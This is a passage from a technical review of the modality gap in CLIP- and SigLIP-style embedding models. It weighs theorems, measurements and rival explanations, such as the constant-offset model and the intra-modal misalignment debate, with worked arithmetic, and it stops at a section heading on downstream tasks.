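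Given any $d + 1$ images and a text that matches none of them, the text has a negative cosine with each image. The reversed text vector therefore has a positive cosine with each, so the $d + 1$ images lie on the same side of a boundary. Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping convex sets, extends this to all the images together. Further standard results yield a boundary whose direction $h$ is a sum of at most $d$ image vectors with positive weights. A text that matches none of those images has a negative dot product with each of them, and therefore with $h$, so it lies on the other side of the boundary.

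The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that zero separates the cosines of matched pairs from those of mismatched pairs. The theorem makes no assumptions about initialisation, missing information or the training process. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the dividing value is zero, because SigLIP's learned offset allows that value to be any number. A model could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero with each text embedding exactly on its image embedding, leaving no gap.

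Real models don't fully meet the assumption either. In the eight SigLIP models that Bangachev and colleagues measured on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the average cosine of mismatched pairs was slightly negative, but at least 5% of mismatched pairs had positive cosines. All eight models still separated the modalities perfectly, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary. CLIP is further from meeting it, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between images and unrelated texts, so the theorem can't explain CLIP's gap, though it may describe an idealised SigLIP.

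### One network for both modalities

If separate encoders are part of the cause, a model that passes images and text through one network should have a smaller gap. Mager and colleagues argue that such a model avoids the problem because each update changes the outputs for both members of a pair, so they can't drift apart independently. They offer no measurements to support this, and the argument is most convincing when the pair is two versions of the same image, since little in the input distinguishes one side from the other. Pixels and words still enter a shared network in different forms, and the network could learn to add a different offset to each. The theorem for sigmoid loss also applies to any vectors that satisfy its conditions, regardless of how many networks produced them.

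E5-V and jina-embeddings-v4 are embedding models of this kind, each built on a language model that also accepts images. Their gaps are relevant, but comparing them with CLIP's can't isolate the effect of sharing a network. The underlying language models have already learned to relate images to text, so they start contrastive training from a very different point than CLIP, and their training data differ too. A controlled test would train a model with one shared network and a model with two separate networks on the same image-text pairs at the same temperature, and measure the gap in each before and after training.

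## Modality as one constant direction added to shared content

The gap vector is an average over thousands of embeddings, so it need not describe any single image and its caption. The *additive model* claims that it does, apart from noise. For image $i$ and its caption, the model says

$$x_i = s_i + c_I + \varepsilon_i, \qquad y_i = s_i + c_T + \eta_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the content that the two share, $c_I$ is a constant that is the same for every image, and $c_T$ is one that is the same for every text. The noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ and $\eta_i$ differ from item to item and average zero. Subtracting the text from the image cancels the content:

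$$x_i - y_i = (c_I - c_T) + (\varepsilon_i - \eta_i)$$

Averaging over many pairs then removes the noise, which leaves the gap vector, $m_I - m_T = c_I - c_T$.

The embeddings don't determine the two constants individually, because adding the same vector to both constants and subtracting it from the content leaves every embedding unchanged. By convention, we can set the content's average to zero, which makes $c_I$ equal to the image mean $m_I$ and $c_T$ equal to the text mean $m_T$. *Mean-centring*, which subtracts each modality's mean from its embeddings, then removes exactly these constants.

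Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of the model in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*. They wanted to find an image classifier's weaknesses by typing descriptions instead of collecting photographs, which requires text embeddings to stand in for image embeddings. They reported that the difference between an image's embedding and its caption's is roughly a constant vector, perpendicular to the variation within each modality. They also proved that under idealised versions of these conditions, a linear function fitted to image embeddings with a regularised squared-error loss does equally well on text embeddings. In their MSCOCO test, a linear classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, averaged over object types) fell from 67.9% on images to 54.3% on captions. The conditions therefore do not hold exactly, though captions that omit an object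 would also lower the score.

*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, which has the same first author, turned these observations into a formal proposition. Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the difference within a matched pair as

$$x - y = c_\perp + \epsilon, \qquad c_\perp \cdot (x_1 - x_2) = 0, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The middle condition is that the constant is perpendicular to the difference between any two image embeddings. The last is that the noise is Gaussian with the same spread in every dimension. They expect the constant to survive training because, as described above, no gradient corrects it.

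### The effect of the constants on a similarity score

Write an image embedding as its mean plus a remainder, $x = m_I + u$, and a text embedding as $y = m_T + v$. Their dot product has four terms:

$$x \cdot y = u \cdot v + u \cdot m_T + m_I \cdot v + m_I \cdot m_T$$

When a set of texts is ranked against one image, $u \cdot m_T$ and $m_I \cdot m_T$ are the same for every text. Only $u \cdot v$, which compares content, and $m_I \cdot v$ can affect the order. If $m_I$ is orthogonal to every difference between the texts' content vectors $v$, then $m_I \cdot v$ is also the same for every text, and the ranking depends only on content.

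The toy embeddings from the first section meet this condition. The photo of the dog is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the captions are (−0.6, 0.8, 0) for "a dog" and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) for "a boat". Moving "a dog" to (−0.96, 0.28, 0) and "a boat" to (−0.28, 0, 0.96) breaks the condition but keeps both captions at length one. The table gives the dog photo's scores with each caption.

| Term | "a dog" | "a boat" | "a dog", moved | "a boat", moved |
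|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u \cdot v$ | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.248 | −0.248 |
| $u \cdot m_T$ | 0 | 0 | −0.136 | −0.136 |
| $m_I \cdot v$ | 0 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| $m_I \cdot m_T$ | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.124 | −0.124 |
| Score | 0.28 | −0.36 | −0.352 | −0.168 |

With the moved captions, the photo of the dog matches "a boat" better than "a dog". The content term is still higher for the right caption, but "a boat" now lies closer to the images along the first axis, and this outweighs the difference in content. The photo of the boat also matches "a boat" better, so every search returns that caption. Setting the first entry of all vectors to zero would restore the right order for the dog photo, with scores of 0.224 for "a dog" and 0 for "a boat".

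Chowers and colleagues prove a general form of the harmless case. If a vector is at right angles to the differences between the candidates, shifting all the candidates by the same multiple of it leaves every query's nearest neighbour unchanged. The vector has the same dot product with every candidate, so the shift changes all the squared distances from a given query by the same amount. The condition applies only to the candidates, so in a search over texts, the images can vary along the vector by any amount.

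With plain dot products, shifting all texts by $t$ would do no harm here even if $t$ weren't at right angles, because it adds the same $x \cdot t$ to each text's score. The right angle matters if one shifts the query instead, or rescales the shifted candidates to length one. In an example of rescaling from Schrodi and colleagues, an image (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3) has a cosine of 0.995 with its own caption, (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and 0.975 with a wrong one, (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). Both captions have the same first entry, yet setting that entry to zero in all three vectors changes the cosines to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption scores higher. The captions' first entries are equal only before rescaling, and at length one they are 0.9996 and 0.946. A constant that a network adds before dividing by length would likewise vary between the final embeddings.

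There is also a difference between the condition in the proposition and the one that a ranking by content alone requires. The proposition puts the *difference* of the means at right angles to the variation, while the score contains $m_I$ itself. If only the difference is at right angles to the texts' variation, then $m_I \cdot v = m_T \cdot v$, and because every text has length one,

$$m_T \cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \|m_T\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right)$$

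This is largest for texts close to the text mean. Captions with typical embeddings would therefore have a small advantage in every search, and shifting the texts along the gap vector would not remove that advantage.

### Groups of pairs and single pairs

To test their proposition, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided MSCOCO pairs at random into groups of 100 and averaged the difference $x - y$ within each group. They treated each pair's deviation from its group average as noise. These are their results for CLIP:

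| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a group's average difference | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Cosine between the average differences of two groups | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Cosine between a group's average difference and the difference of two images | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Average noise in each dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cosine between the noise of two pairs | 0.00 | 0.10 |

They find similar patterns in ImageBind, a model that embeds several modalities in one space, when images, audio or video are paired with captions. They conclude that the gap is a constant vector because its length and direction hardly change between groups.

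The figures for single pairs are quite different. Zhang and colleagues (2023), also using MSCOCO, measured a distance of 1.18 ± 0.03 between an image and its own caption for CLIP ViT-B/32, and a cosine of only 0.70 ± 0.06 between a single pair's difference and the average difference. Because both embeddings have length one, a distance of 1.18 corresponds to a cosine of $1 - 1.18^2/2 \approx 0.30$ between image and caption. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean score of 30.48 for MSCOCO pairs after dividing the cosine by the temperature. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, that is also a cosine of 0.30.

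The constant explains about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption. With a cosine of 0.3, that squared distance is $2 - 2 \times 0.3 = 1.4$. The constant contributes $0.83^2 \approx 0.69$, or 49%, and the other 0.71 is specific to the pair. The direction figure gives the same share, since $0.70^2 = 0.49$. Subtracting the gap vector from a photo's embedding would reduce the typical distance to its caption from 1.18 to about 0.84. Based on Liang and colleagues' averages, an unrelated caption would be about 1.01 from the shifted photo.

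The agreement of 0.99 between groups follows from the averaging. If the pair-specific part has an average squared length of $s^2$ and is independent across pairs, the cosine between the average differences of two groups of $n$ pairs is about

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + s^2/n}$$

With $\|g\|^2 = 0.69$ and $s^2 = 0.71$, this gives an agreement of 0.49 between single pairs and 0.99 between groups of 100. Even a gap of length 0.3, which would explain only 11% of the squared distance, would give 0.93 between groups of 100. Averaging removes any variation with a mean of zero, so it doesn't require the Gaussian noise that Zhang and colleagues use to justify it. The high agreement between groups is therefore not evidence that individual pairs have nearly the same difference.

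Groups that share a subject are a better test, because averaging within them doesn't remove differences that depend on the subject. Zhang and colleagues (2023) averaged the image-text difference within each object class and compared it with the overall average difference. The cosine between the two was 0.94 ± 0.04 on MSCOCO and 0.83 ± 0.05 on ImageNet. At those values, about 12% of the squared length of a class's difference on MSCOCO, and 31% on ImageNet, lies outside the constant direction. Some of this may be leftover noise, particularly on ImageNet, which has class names instead of a caption for each photograph. The rest would mean that the offset between images and text depends somewhat on their subject.

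Their measurements on other models are close to those for CLIP. The cosine between a single pair's difference and the average difference was 0.67 for ConVIRT, which pairs medical images with text, and 0.79 for VideoCLIP, which embeds videos, and CLASP, which embeds amino-acid sequences. The constant therefore explains 45% of the squared distance in ConVIRT and 62% in the other two.

The same arithmetic shows how an image embedding divides among the parts of the additive model. If the noise in an image is unrelated to its content and to the noise in its caption, the average squared length of the shared content equals the average cosine of matched pairs minus that of unrelated pairs. Published averages for CLIP disagree. Liang and colleagues' averages imply cosines of 0.47 between images and 0.15 between images and unrelated texts, while *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings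 (SpLiCE)* (2024) puts them at about 0.3 and 0. The table uses a matched cosine of 0.30 with both sets of averages.

| Part of an image's squared length | With averages of 0.47 and 0.15 | With averages of 0.3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Image constant | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Content shared with the caption | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Remainder | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In both columns, the remainder is larger than the shared content. It is the model's noise term, but it would include everything the image shows and the caption omits. The two sets of averages imply nearly the same gap. If unrelated texts also have an average cosine of 0.3, as *SpLiCE* reports, the second set gives a distance of $\sqrt{0.3 + 0.3 - 0} \approx 0.77$ between the means, close to the measured 0.82. The two sets differ mostly in the size of the constant that both modalities share.

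*SpLiCE* also reports that all the average cosines become zero after mean-centring. Subtracting the means makes the average dot products exactly zero for any data, so this result is not independent evidence for the model.

### How close the gap is to a right angle

The only evidence from the orthogonality test is the spread of the cosines, which is 0.06. Their mean of 0.00 is uninformative because reversing the order of subtraction for any two images flips the sign of the cosine, so the values average to zero whatever the gap's direction.

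If the gap were a random direction in 512 dimensions, the spread would be about 0.044, slightly less than the measured 0.06. The squared cosine is the share of an image difference that lies along the gap, so images vary nearly twice as much along the gap as along an average direction ($0.06^2 = 0.0036$, against $1/512 \approx 0.0020$). The gap is nearly perpendicular to most image differences, as is nearly every other direction in a space of this size. The measured spread does rule out a gap that lies mainly along a direction in which images differ strongly.

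How much the leftover variation matters depends on the score. Sharma and Saxena split the dot product along a single direction $d$ of length one. With $\beta_x = x \cdot d$ and $\beta_y = y \cdot d$ for the projections, and $x_\perp$ and $y_\perp$ for what remains of the two embeddings, the score is

$$x \cdot y = x_\perp \cdot y_\perp + \beta_x \beta_y$$

Now write each projection as its modality's average plus a deviation, $\beta_x = \bar\beta_I + r_x$ and $\beta_y = \bar\beta_T + r_y$. The product becomes

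$$\beta_x\beta_y = \bar\beta_I\bar\beta_T + \bar\beta_I r_y + \bar\beta_T r_x + r_x r_y$$

In a search from image to text, $\bar\beta_I r_y$ adds more to the scores of texts that lie further towards the images, whatever the query shows. From the averages above, $\bar\beta_I$ is about 0.39 in CLIP. If texts vary along the gap as much as images do, $r_y$ is typically about 0.04, and the term shifts a text's score by about 0.016. This is small compared with the difference of 0.15 or more between matched and unrelated pairs. But at a temperature of 1/100, it changes a text's weight in the softmax by a factor of about five, enough to reorder texts with similar scores.

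Neither paper by Zhang directly measured how texts vary. Zhang and colleagues (2024) infer that the gap is also orthogonal to differences between texts because it is constant. The inference fails if the pair-specific noise extends along the gap. Chowers and colleagues plotted the cosines for both modalities in several models and found them close to zero, but they acknowledge that the real gap vector is not fully orthogonal to either modality. They therefore remove the gap vector's components along the directions in which the candidates vary before shifting the candidates.

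How much of the vector remains after this step depends on the number of candidates. Ten class names vary in at most nine dimensions, so even a random vector in 512 dimensions would keep about 99% of its length. More than 512 candidates may vary in every direction, which would leave nothing of the vector. Chowers and colleagues note that the remaining part can be much shorter than the gap. They also offer a looser version of the method that ignores directions of low variance, which slightly changes the rankings.

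The distribution of the noise also fits the proposition less well than it seems to. If the noise were spread equally across all 512 dimensions, the cosines between noise vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.044. The measured value is 0.10, which would be expected from about 100 equally used dimensions, so the noise seems to be concentrated in part of the space.

Image embeddings also have a large constant component outside the gap direction. Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that they average zero there, with a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across the vector's entries. But 512 entries of typical size 0.02 form a vector of length $0.02 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.45$, more than half the length of the gap. The two sets of averages used above imply lengths of 0.56 and 0.39 for this component. In CLIP, texts must share most of it, since the image and text means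 differ only along the gap.

### One direction among many

The difference between any two mean embeddings is a single vector, whether the means are of images and text or of photographs with and without dogs. Calling the modality gap one-dimensional is therefore an empirical claim only if it means something more, for example that the gap's direction stays the same across datasets or that embeddings vary more along it than along any other direction.

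Sharma and Saxena separated the modalities perfectly using the leading principal component of the pooled embeddings (the direction in which they vary most), which can be found without modality labels. Across their 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, the direction estimated on half of the data accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means in the other half. The leading directions from the two halves had a cosine of at least 0.998. Directions from different datasets passed the stability test in 62 of 63 comparisons, which is more informative because two random halves of one dataset would be expected to agree.

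The result means that no direction of content varies as much as the offset between the modalities. In a pool with equal numbers of images and texts, the gap contributes $\|g\|^2/4 \approx 0.17$ to the variance. The averages from Liang and colleagues give a total variance of about 0.68, so the gap accounts for about a quarter of it. The averages in *SpLiCE* give slightly under a fifth. The figures of 94.4% to 99.9% are shares of the distance between the means, not of the variation in the embeddings.

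The AUC was 1.0 along the leading direction but only 0.437 to 0.781 along the second principal component. Much of this contrast is expected if the leading direction holds nearly all the distance between the means, because the second component is at right angles to it and can hold very little of that distance. The value of 0.781 still indicates some modality information outside the leading direction in at least one case.

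CLIP's gap is also far larger than it needs to be for a perfect score. With a spread of 0.06 in the cosine, images deviate from their mean by only about 0.044 along the gap. The image and text means are 0.82 apart, nearly 19 times that deviation. If texts vary as little as images and both distributions are roughly normal, a gap a quarter as long would still give an AUC of about 0.9995. Sharma and Saxena limit their claim to the separation of the means because they found other differences between the modalities after mean-centring.

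Schrodi and colleagues looked at individual embedding coordinates instead of principal components. For each coordinate in CLIP and SigLIP, they compared the mean over images with the mean over texts on MSCOCO. Most coordinates had similar means, but a few differed greatly, including the two mentioned earlier that separate the modalities on their own. Setting the coordinates to zero one after another, starting with the largest differences, gradually closed the gap.

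The gap's concentration in a few coordinates is separate from its having one dominant direction. A gap vector of length 0.82 spread evenly over 512 coordinates would differ by only 0.036 in each but would be just as one-dimensional. The contrastive loss gives no reason for a few coordinates to dominate, because rotating all image and text embeddings together changes every coordinate but leaves every cosine unchanged. The cause must lie in the networks or the optimisation method, which treat coordinates individually.

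The coordinates with the largest differences, which contribute most to the gap, also had large variance across inputs in one modality and almost none in the other. If the gap were a strictly constant offset at right angles to all variation, these coordinates would have almost no variance in either modality.

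## What still differs once the two means are matched

Mean-centring gives each coordinate the same average in both modalities, but it doesn't change how much the coordinate varies in each. Suppose that after centring, one coordinate is zero for every caption but either 0.3 or −0.3 for every image. Both averages are zero, but the coordinate still distinguishes every image from every caption.

Sharma and Saxena found that the image and text distributions remained distinguishable after mean-centring in 21 of their 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. They don't name the test they used, so we can't tell from this count how large the differences were. In all 23 combinations, the variation left after centring extended over several dimensions. That alone is not evidence against a constant offset, because embeddings must vary in many directions to represent content.

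Some of the remaining directions matter for tasks but carry almost no information about modality. Semantic directions at right angles to the main gap direction had a median effect of 0.0707 on classification, while 95% of random directions had an effect below 0.0015. For retrieval, the corresponding figures were 0.0083 and 0.0012. Yet classifying inputs as images or texts using these semantic directions was close to chance. For example, a direction could separate dogs from boats in both photos and captions without separating photos from captions. Sharma and Saxena therefore don't treat such directions as a return of the gap. The other part of the residual still differs between images and texts, and a constant offset doesn't capture it.

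### Two off-centre ellipsoids

Levi and Gilboa (2024) describe the shapes of the image and text distributions in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*. They study CLIP's output vectors before the model scales them to length one, since scaling discards each vector's length. Their main measurements use CLIP ViT-B/32 and the MSCOCO validation set.

Subtracting CLIP's image mean from every image vector left vectors with an average length of 7.59 and a standard deviation of 0.44. No image was near the mean. The vectors lie in a *thin shell* around an empty centre, and the caption vectors follow the same pattern. This is normal in high dimensions. For vectors with 512 independent, normally distributed entries of equal variance, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the average length. CLIP's figure is 6%, which would correspond to about 150 such entries.

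A few coordinates vary much more than the rest, so the shell is stretched rather than spherical. Coordinates also correlate with one another, which tilts the shell relative to the axes. Levi and Gilboa conclude from this that each modality occupies a tilted ellipsoid with its own centre and radii. Many other shapes would produce the same variances and correlations, so "ellipsoid" is best read as a summary of how the embeddings spread. Matching the means gives the two shells a common centre, but they still don't coincide because their radii differ.

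Neither ellipsoid is centred on the origin. The length of the mean is 0.94 times the overall spread for images and 1.03 times for texts. If all vectors have similar lengths and the mean is $r$ times as long as the spread, two unrelated vectors have an average cosine of $r^2/(1+r^2)$. That gives 0.47 for images and 0.51 for texts, the same values that Liang and colleagues found when they measured the cones.

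An embedding's position relative to the mean indicates how typical it is. Levi and Gilboa define the *conformity* of an embedding as its average cosine with all others of its modality. For $n$ embeddings $v_k$ of length one with mean $m$, this is simply

$$C(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v \cdot v_k = v \cdot m = \|m\|\cos(v, m)$$

apart from the negligible effect of counting $v$ itself. The correlation of 0.9998 that they report between conformity and the cosine with the mean is therefore close to automatic. (The slopes they print, 1.461 for images and 1.411 for texts, are the reciprocals of the expected $\|m\|$, so they seem to describe the line with its axes swapped.) In their examples, images with high conformity show scenes that could be anywhere, while those with low conformity show distinctive people or objects.

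Levi and Gilboa argue that this arrangement helps the model deal with *false negatives*, pairs that the loss treats as mismatched even though the text fits the image. A plain photo of a beach suits many captions in a large batch, so the model does best to give it moderate scores with all of them. On a sphere centred on the origin, no point has a moderate cosine with all the others. They illustrate this with 1,000 random vectors in 512 dimensions, centred first on the origin and then on the point (10, 5, 5, 0, …). After the shift, a vector at the centre has a cosine of about 0.48 with a typical member, while two typical members have a cosine of about 0.23. A model can therefore give an ambiguous item moderate scores by placing it near the mean. This works like the effective temperature of a narrow cone, but with a separate adjustment for each item.

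The account predicts that themes common in the training data lie nearer the mean. Levi and Gilboa test this with conformity, which they compute from the embeddings. Because conformity is almost the same quantity as closeness to the mean, the test can't confirm that frequency in the training data determines an embedding's position. An independent count of themes in the training data could test this directly.

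To test whether the ellipsoid's position suits the loss, they subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the image mean from every image embedding, left the text embeddings unchanged, and computed the loss over all 5,000 validation pairs. The loss was lowest near $\alpha = 0$, the trained position. Moving the images towards the origin lowered the loss for correctly matched items but raised it for mismatched ones, which fits the idea that the offset limits the loss from errors. But the rest of the model had adapted to the trained position, a weakness this test shares with Liang and colleagues' similar one.

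Levi and Gilboa extend the argument to the gap. An ordinary photo can have an unusual caption, so the image should lie near the image mean and the caption far from the text mean. These requirements would conflict if both had the same embedding. They also found that the distributions of conformity for images and texts match best near the trained position. The argument gives a reason for an image and its caption not to coincide, but it doesn't explain why the two *means* should differ, since two ellipsoids with the same centre would also allow a central image to have an outlying caption.

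### A gap measure based on neighbours

Dhimoïla and colleagues use a measure of the gap that still works when the means match. It comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. For each image and each caption, they find the distance to its tenth nearest neighbour among the image embeddings. They then choose the cut-off distance that best separates images from captions, and the accuracy of that cut-off is the out-of-distribution score. With equal numbers of images and captions, a score of 0.5 means that the cut-off does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it classifies every image and caption correctly.

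They compared several ways of removing the gap from CLIP embeddings:

| Change to the embeddings | Distance between means | Linear classifier accuracy | Relative gap | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Mean-centring | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Project out each modality's own mean | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Project out the gap vector | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
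| Zero the coordinates found by Schrodi and colleagues | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Remove directions active for only one modality | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Mean-centring and the two projections below it make the means identical by construction, so the distances of 0.00 between them carry no information. The classifier accuracy of 0.50 for these methods doesn't show that the two distributions have merged. The classifier is a logistic regression, and when two equally large groups have the same mean, its best solution gives every embedding dimension zero weight, however different the groups' shapes.

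The two measures on the right show that they haven't. A relative gap of 0.45 means an image is still 82% as far from its own caption as from an unrelated image, on this measure's scale. After mean-centring, the neighbour distances still identify the modality 99% of the time. The additive model allows for this only if its noise terms have different distributions in the two modalities, so the noise must include structure specific to images or to texts. However, like AUC, the 99% score doesn't measure the size of the mismatch.

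Projecting out the gap vector lowers the score more than mean-centring does. If Dhimoïla and colleagues did not rescale the embeddings afterwards, the only difference is that centring keeps the variation along the gap direction and projection removes it, so losing that variation would account for the whole drop from 0.99 to 0.89. Any rescaling would complicate the comparison, because projection keeps the part of the mean that images and texts share, while centring removes it.

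Zeroing the coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues identified leaves a distance of 0.22 between the means, and a linear classifier still separates the modalities perfectly. The method in the last row uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Dropping the directions that are active for only one modality gives the lowest out-of-distribution score, 0.63. This is still above chance, so the distributions differ somewhat even in the directions that both modalities use.

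The offset also changes between datasets. In a separate comparison on rebuilt embeddings, Dhimoïla and colleagues estimated the means on a million image-text pairs from LAION, a large public web dataset. Subtracting these means reduced CLIP's gap on LAION from 0.72 to 0.01, but on MSCOCO only from 0.81 to 0.35. For SigLIP2, the gap on MSCOCO fell from 1.05 to 0.51. These results are compatible with the stable gap direction that Sharma and Saxena found, since the offset's length and smaller components can change while its main direction stays nearly the same.

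### Whether image-to-image similarities are reliable

If images carry structure that captions lack, that structure should affect comparisons between images. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that CLIP's similarities within one modality are unreliable because the loss never compares two images or two texts. They call this problem *intra-modal misalignment*. For example, if an image has a cosine of 0.3 with each of two captions, the cosine between the captions could be anything from −0.82 to 1.

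To test this, they replaced image-to-image comparisons with text-to-image comparisons. For each query image, they kept both encoders frozen and adjusted an artificial word at the end of "a photo of" until the phrase's text embedding was as close as possible to the image's embedding. They then searched for similar images with that text embedding. The method uses no information beyond the original image embedding, so they attribute any gain to CLIP being better calibrated between modalities than within one.

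Search improved for all five models, as measured by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high when relevant items come first. Averaged over 15 datasets, the score rose from 39.2 to 41.2 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 55.5 to 58.3 for SigLIP. The reverse method, which turns a caption into artificial image patches, raised CLIP ViT-B/32's score on caption-to-caption search from 37.7 to 40.6.

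Mistretta and colleagues also ran three controls. When they turned images into text and compared them with written class names, CLIP ViT-B/32's classification accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%, so the conversion is not helpful in itself. The conversion barely helped SLIP, a relative of CLIP whose loss also compares two altered versions of each image (35.1 to 35.3 for the smaller model). In the third control, they fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 1, which closed the gap, and the conversion then lowered its image search score from 27.0 to 24.2. But this fine-tuning had already damaged image search, since a copy fine-tuned at a temperature of 1/100 scored 39.3 without conversion.

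Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the theory and the interpretation of the results. Their theoretical point is that each image has cosines with many texts, and together these determine its position. If the rows of $X_T$ are $d$ text embeddings in $d$ dimensions, the rows of $X_I$ are the image embeddings, and $S$ holds the cosines between them, then

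$$S = X_T X_I^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad X_I^\top = X_T^{-1} S$$

The cosines determine the image embeddings and all similarities between images. The inverse exists only if the text embeddings are linearly independent. Herzog and Wang state a weaker condition, that the text embeddings are all different.

The algebra is correct under that condition, but training rewards a margin, not exact cosines. An image embedding can move along a direction in which texts barely vary without changing the loss much, even though its similarity to other images changes considerably. Training therefore constrains the similarities between images much more than the two-caption example suggests, but less than the equation implies.

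The empirical part of the rebuttal is stronger. Herzog and Wang repeated one of Mistretta and colleagues' experiments on an easy dataset of cat and dog photos. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 99.3 with text queries but only 87.1 with image queries, the kind of difference that had suggested misalignment. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored even lower with image queries, at 81.8 and 84.3. A loss that ignores comparisons between images can't explain the scores of those two models. Herzog and Wang attribute the low scores to ambiguous queries. A photo of a cat on a sofa also resembles photos of dogs on sofas, and the photo alone doesn't indicate that only the animal matters.

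The pattern was similar when the models classified images from a few labelled examples. With 16 examples per class, comparing each image with the class averages gave a mean accuracy over 11 datasets of 82.5% for SigLIP, 78.2% for DINOv2 and 73.5% for CLIP. With only one example per class, DINOv2 did better than SigLIP. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, but it does show that a model trained only on image-text pairs can produce good similarities between images.

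If ambiguity is the problem, discarding everything except the main subject should help, even without converting images to text. Herzog and Wang embedded "a photo of" followed by each ImageNet class name and kept the directions in which these embeddings vary most, half as many as the space has dimensions. They projected all images onto these directions and compared images only with images. The table gives mean average precision over 13 datasets.

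| Model | Loss also compares images with images | Original images | Query converted to text | Projected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | no | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | no | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

The projection improves results more than the conversion in every model that had both, and it helps SigLIP2 about as much as SigLIP. Herzog and Wang conclude that the conversion worked because a single artificial word can hold little beyond the main subject. This would also explain the drop in classification, where the class names already pick out the subject and an imperfect copy of the image can only lose information. It explains SLIP less well. If the gain comes from reducing an image to one word, the conversion should have improved SLIP too, as the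 projection did. SLIP is a weaker model, so its text encoder may produce poor conversions, but this part of Mistretta and colleagues' evidence has not been fully explained.

Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment. But the experiments remove most of the reason to believe in it, because the supposed symptoms also appear in models trained by comparing images with each other. Both remedies improve search by removing parts of the image embedding that class names don't describe. Whether those parts are a defect depends on the task. When Herzog and Wang searched driving scenes by weather and by time of day, the projection lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's precision by 2.3% and 1.0%, respectively.

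### What modality-specific information is for

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-Modal Representation Learning*, prove that a model pays a price if it gives every image exactly the same embedding as its caption. Let $X_V$ be the image, $X_T$ the caption and $Y$ something to predict, such as the weather. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If both encoders produce the same embedding $Z$, it can hold only what can be computed from the image alone and also from the caption alone. Hence

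$$I(Z;Y) \le \min\{I(X_V;Y),\, I(X_T;Y)\}$$

A predictor that sees the original image and caption has at least the larger of the two amounts. The best possible prediction loss from $Z$ is therefore worse by at least

$$\Delta_p = |I(X_V;Y) - I(X_T;Y)|$$

Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, every photo shows which it is, and no caption mentions it. The photo then provides one bit of information about the weather and the caption provides none, so the difference, $\Delta_p$, is one bit. If each photo and its caption have identical embeddings, a predictor that uses those embeddings can only guess the weather.

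Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem's bound also holds whenever each text embedding determines its image's embedding and vice versa. Adding a fixed vector to every image embedding preserves that relation, so a model whose pairs differ only by a constant would lose just as much information. The theorem therefore does not support a constant gap. Avoiding the loss requires differences between image and caption embeddings that vary from pair to pair, and these differences remain after mean-centring.

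How much performance suffers also depends on the task. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on MSCOCO with an extra term that pulled matched pairs together, performance at searching between images and captions on another dataset, Flickr30K, hardly changed. This search relies on information the two modalities share, so it is a poor test of whether a model has lost information found in only one of them. To preserve that information, they proposed extra output layers that produce a second set of features for each modality, and a loss that pushes these features towards right angles with the shared ones.

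Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that ordinary models already have a similar division without such a loss. In their description, an embedding is the sum of a shared part $\gamma$ and a part $\omega$ that lies in a subspace specific to images or to texts. Some of the image-specific directions respond to logos or badly cropped pictures, and some of the text-specific ones to news writing or lists of names. If the shared, image-specific and text-specific subspaces are all at right angles to one another, the score between an image $x$ and a text $y$ is

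$$x \cdot y = \gamma_x \cdot \gamma_y$$

while the score between two images $x$ and $x'$ is

$$x \cdot x' = \gamma_x \cdot \gamma_{x'} + \omega_x \cdot \omega_{x'}$$

In this idealised case, the image-specific part affects comparisons between images but adds nothing to the dot product of an image and a text. The contrastive loss would then do little to remove it, although this part takes up some of the embedding's fixed length. In real models, the subspaces are only approximately at right angles, so some modality-specific information can still affect search across modalities.

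## What removing the modality direction does to downstream tasks

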